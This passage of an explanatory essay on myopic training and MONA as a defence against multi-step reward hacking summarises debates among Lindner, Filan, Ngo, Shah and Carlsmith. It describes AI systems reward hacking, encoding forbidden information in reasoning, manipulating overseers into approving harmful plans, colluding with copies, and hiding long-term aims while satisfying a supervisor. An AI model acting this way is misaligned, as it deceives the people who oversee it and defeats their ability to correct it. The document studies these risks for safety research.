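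The approval here came from the value function of a well-behaved policy. Adding large random errors to this approval made a completely myopic agent fail at the task. Letting training count a few more steps of real reward restored good performance, and a range of horizons was still short enough to prevent the hack.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers relied on a penalty for long code to discourage this. Flattery is also a single-step hack. Lindner told Filan that ordinary training on human ratings already resembles MONA, because it usually rewards one response at a time, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update is the kind of failure that MONA would not prevent.

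MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was weaker than it looked, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of positions, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected MONA to produce systems well above human level in some fields, because he often recognizes a good research proposal that he couldn't have written. This is plausible for research proposals, but it doesn't show how much performance MONA would lose on other tasks.

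Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They concede that even with perfect training, MONA doesn't guarantee protection against multi-step hacks. An action that looks good for its own sake may happen to set up a hack that a later step exploits. A shorter horizon also doesn't always reduce total reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

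Lindner hoped later work would test MONA on realistic agents, which had become much easier to train since the project began. He also wanted to know whether MONA could stop models from hiding information in their written reasoning. This problem resembles the loan experiment because a model may earn its final reward partly through what it wrote earlier.

### Does approval only move the horizon?

MONA can match ordinary reinforcement learning if the overseer's approval equals the discounted optimal value of the next state, because choosing the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval is then optimal. If the approval comes from an expert's value function instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. In both cases, the agent still optimizes only one step ahead and relies on the overseer's values to account for later outcomes.

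In 2020, Ngo used this equivalence to argue that myopic training has little to offer. Let M(x, a) be any approval function. It is also the optimal Q-function for an ordinary learner with the reward

R(x, a, x′) = M(x, a) − γ·max over a′ of M(x′, a′).

In the five-cell corridor, a step right from cell 2 has a value of 0.81, and the best action in cell 3 has a value of 0.9. The formula gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is the corridor's original reward for that step. A myopic learner rewarded with M and a far-sighted learner rewarded with R therefore have the same best policy. Ngo concluded that if planning ahead helps one of them choose well, it helps the other too, so myopic training gives no special protection against far-sighted reasoning.

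He also thought approval made training much harder. An ordinary trainer can wait for the reply to an agent's email before deciding whether sending it was a good idea, but an overseer giving approval has to judge the email before anyone answers. To train a program like AlphaGo this way, the overseer would have to understand the value of each move in advance, whereas the actual AlphaGo learned from who won.

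Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic reasoning. He still argued for myopic training because he thought mistakes in approval were less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A boat-racing program that earned points for hitting targets learned to steer in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly. A person approving each move would have objected to the circling. For a harmful long plan to be attractive to an AI, that person would have to approve of many separate steps that she could see.

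Ngo replied that a person who notices bad behavior can penalize it under either method. The two eventually agreed that much depends on whether people can judge an action without predicting its results. Shah thought they could, and expected overseers to be more capable than the agent in training because other AI systems would help them. Ngo doubted that overseers could use approval to train a competitive agent without relying on detailed predictions.

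He was especially concerned about manipulation. In his example, which Filan discussed with Lindner, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If she imagines persuasive propaganda for AI, it may convince her before the AI has written it, and she then rewards the paragraph that leads to it.

Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy of this kind could earn the most approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it because its early steps would usually look odd and earn less. Filan wasn't fully convinced, and imagined an AI that designs chemicals and happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and agreeable. If the overseer foresees her own future approval and treats it as a good sign, each slightly stronger version earns more approval, and training can reach a harmful chemical in small steps.

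They concluded that approval is most dangerous when an overseer foresees a plan's good-looking result but not the bad way in which the agent will achieve it. An overseer who can't foresee the result gives the plan no extra credit, and one who sees the whole plan rejects it. Lindner thought it was rare to foresee the result without the method, but he agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, because some traders might realize that a hack will work without telling anyone why.

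Farquhar and colleagues observed a similar problem in the loan experiment. They replaced the approval with the result of having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The summaries again began to convey nationality through their tone, and the copy's decisions varied with nationality. Training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on later results.

The choice of approval therefore largely determines what MONA protects against. The options below run from the safest to ordinary reinforcement learning:

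| How the overseer forms her approval | Main cost or remaining danger |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | It excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She may misjudge it |
| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast may include the gains from a hack |
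| She finishes the task herself in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | All the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning return |

The equivalence between approval and reward is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the agent can't influence how the overseer forms her approval. It also compares only the best policies, not how training reaches them or how people make mistakes. An overseer usually judges whether an action makes sense rather than calculating M with some error, and this may be safer than scoring final results. The MONA experiments support that view for three simple tasks, but they don't test Ngo's harder case, an agent whose plans are too complex for anyone to approve without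 modelling them in detail.

### Short-sighted helpers for long projects

If people can recognize good steps, a myopic system might help them with goals that take years. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a next step, she rewards it if the proposal is good, and the AI cares only about that reward. If she can tell good steps from bad ones and the AI can't take control of the reward, its best strategy is to suggest steps that lead toward the money.

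Critics such as Yudkowsky would say that a superhuman AI must be steering toward a distant goal somewhere in this process, so the usual dangers return. Carlsmith accepts that the AI applies its abilities to the distant future, but only in ways that earn reward now. If the supervisor makes mistakes, she gets plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but different from getting a plan the AI designed to give itself power.

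He expects that much research on AI safety could proceed in this way, through tasks such as finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers. People also want AI systems to avoid distant harms. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't explode for ten years. A myopic model can learn to refuse without caring about what happens in ten years, because its trainers do care and show their disapproval now.

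Carlsmith takes four objections seriously. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to control whether a model's goals are short-term. Somebody could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one, for instance by running it in a loop. And companies may prefer to train long-horizon agents directly because they perform better. The first two objections concern whether the method works at all, but the last two could defeat it even if it does, because they depend on what other people do with the technology.

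### Reward-seekers and distant incentives

A *reward-seeker* is a model whose own goal is to receive a high reward. Even if it cares only about the reward for its present action, it may have reason to respond to promises or threats about the distant future, because that reward can come late or from somebody other than the developer.

Suppose a model expects a reward of 1 for following its developer's instructions. It also thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody will later access the training records and change the action's reward to 100 if it ignored the instructions. That possibility is worth 2 in expectation, so the model disobeys. Its discount factor doesn't prevent this if its goal is the final reward recorded for the action, regardless of when it is recorded. A model that cares only about the reward recorded at the time would not respond to the possibility of a later change. Both models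 could behave identically in training if nobody changes rewards afterwards.

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* considers which far-sighted habits current training methods would remove from reward-seeking models. If training includes situations where models can betray their copies, methods that credit individual actions should teach them to do so, because betrayal earns more reward at that step. Selection among whole models could instead favor collusion, as in the experiments with population-based training.

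The commenter is more worried about *anthropic capture*, in which a model comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation and acts to please whoever runs it. Training may barely discourage this belief, because a model that thinks its simulators want it to do well in training behaves exactly as its developers hope, leaving them nothing to correct. Its behavior could change once it decides that the simulators want something else. The argument is speculative, but behavioral tests can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same action.

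### From a safe step to a safe system

MONA's theorem guarantees that, at each step, training gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. This excludes one important source of long-range steering, the agent's own expected future reward. The theorem doesn't limit how small risks add up over many steps, and it covers only the agent and its training.

Whether the guarantee holds for a whole system depends on further conditions. The list below draws on the experiments and arguments above, but it is not a theorem. Each condition can be tested against a hypothetical hospital that trains an AI system to buy medicines, using a pharmacist's approval of each order as the reward.

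1. **The long-run judgment comes from a trusted source.** Suppose the pharmacist starts to rely on a program that forecasts how much each order will save. The program correctly predicts that a new supplier will be cheap, but it doesn't reveal that the supplier saves money by skipping safety checks. She approves, and the system learns to prefer such suppliers. As in the loan experiment with the unchanging copy, the agent is still myopic, but its approval now rewards a result without regard to how the agent achieves it.

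2. **Nothing selects the system over a longer window.** Suppose the hospital trains twenty versions and keeps the one that spent least over the year. The winner may be a version that lets stocks run down just before the accounts close. No version learned to do this from the pharmacist's approval, but the annual comparison favors any that happens to do it. Selecting by her approval of individual orders would avoid this, though the hospital would have to ignore information that it cares about.

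3. **Persistent state is limited, and the overseer can inspect it.** Suppose the system keeps notes for later calls, and one note records that orders below $500 don't need a second signature. This is true and useful. Later calls read it and split large orders into small ones to avoid delays. The pharmacist sees sensible orders but never the notes that connect them. Deleting the notes every night would break the connection, but the system would also forget which patients are allergic to what.

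4. **The overseer can assess each step.** A contract for 900 medicines is too large for the pharmacist to check as a single step, so a bad clause could easily get through. Single boxes are easy to check, but she may not notice that hundreds of them have made the hospital dependent on one factory. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner adds that it should also be too small for the system to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

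These conditions can conflict with the reasons for using such a system. Stored text let Carlini's agents work on a compiler for two weeks, and companies normally judge a product by its results over months. A developer who drops one of the conditions to improve performance can still truthfully say that the training was myopic.

A system could also meet all four conditions and still fail, because none of them controls goals that a model gets from something other than its reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a character of its own, which could lead it to pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. If the hospital's system were built from a language model that already had long-term aims, it could place every order to the pharmacist's satisfaction while waiting for a chance to pursue those aims.
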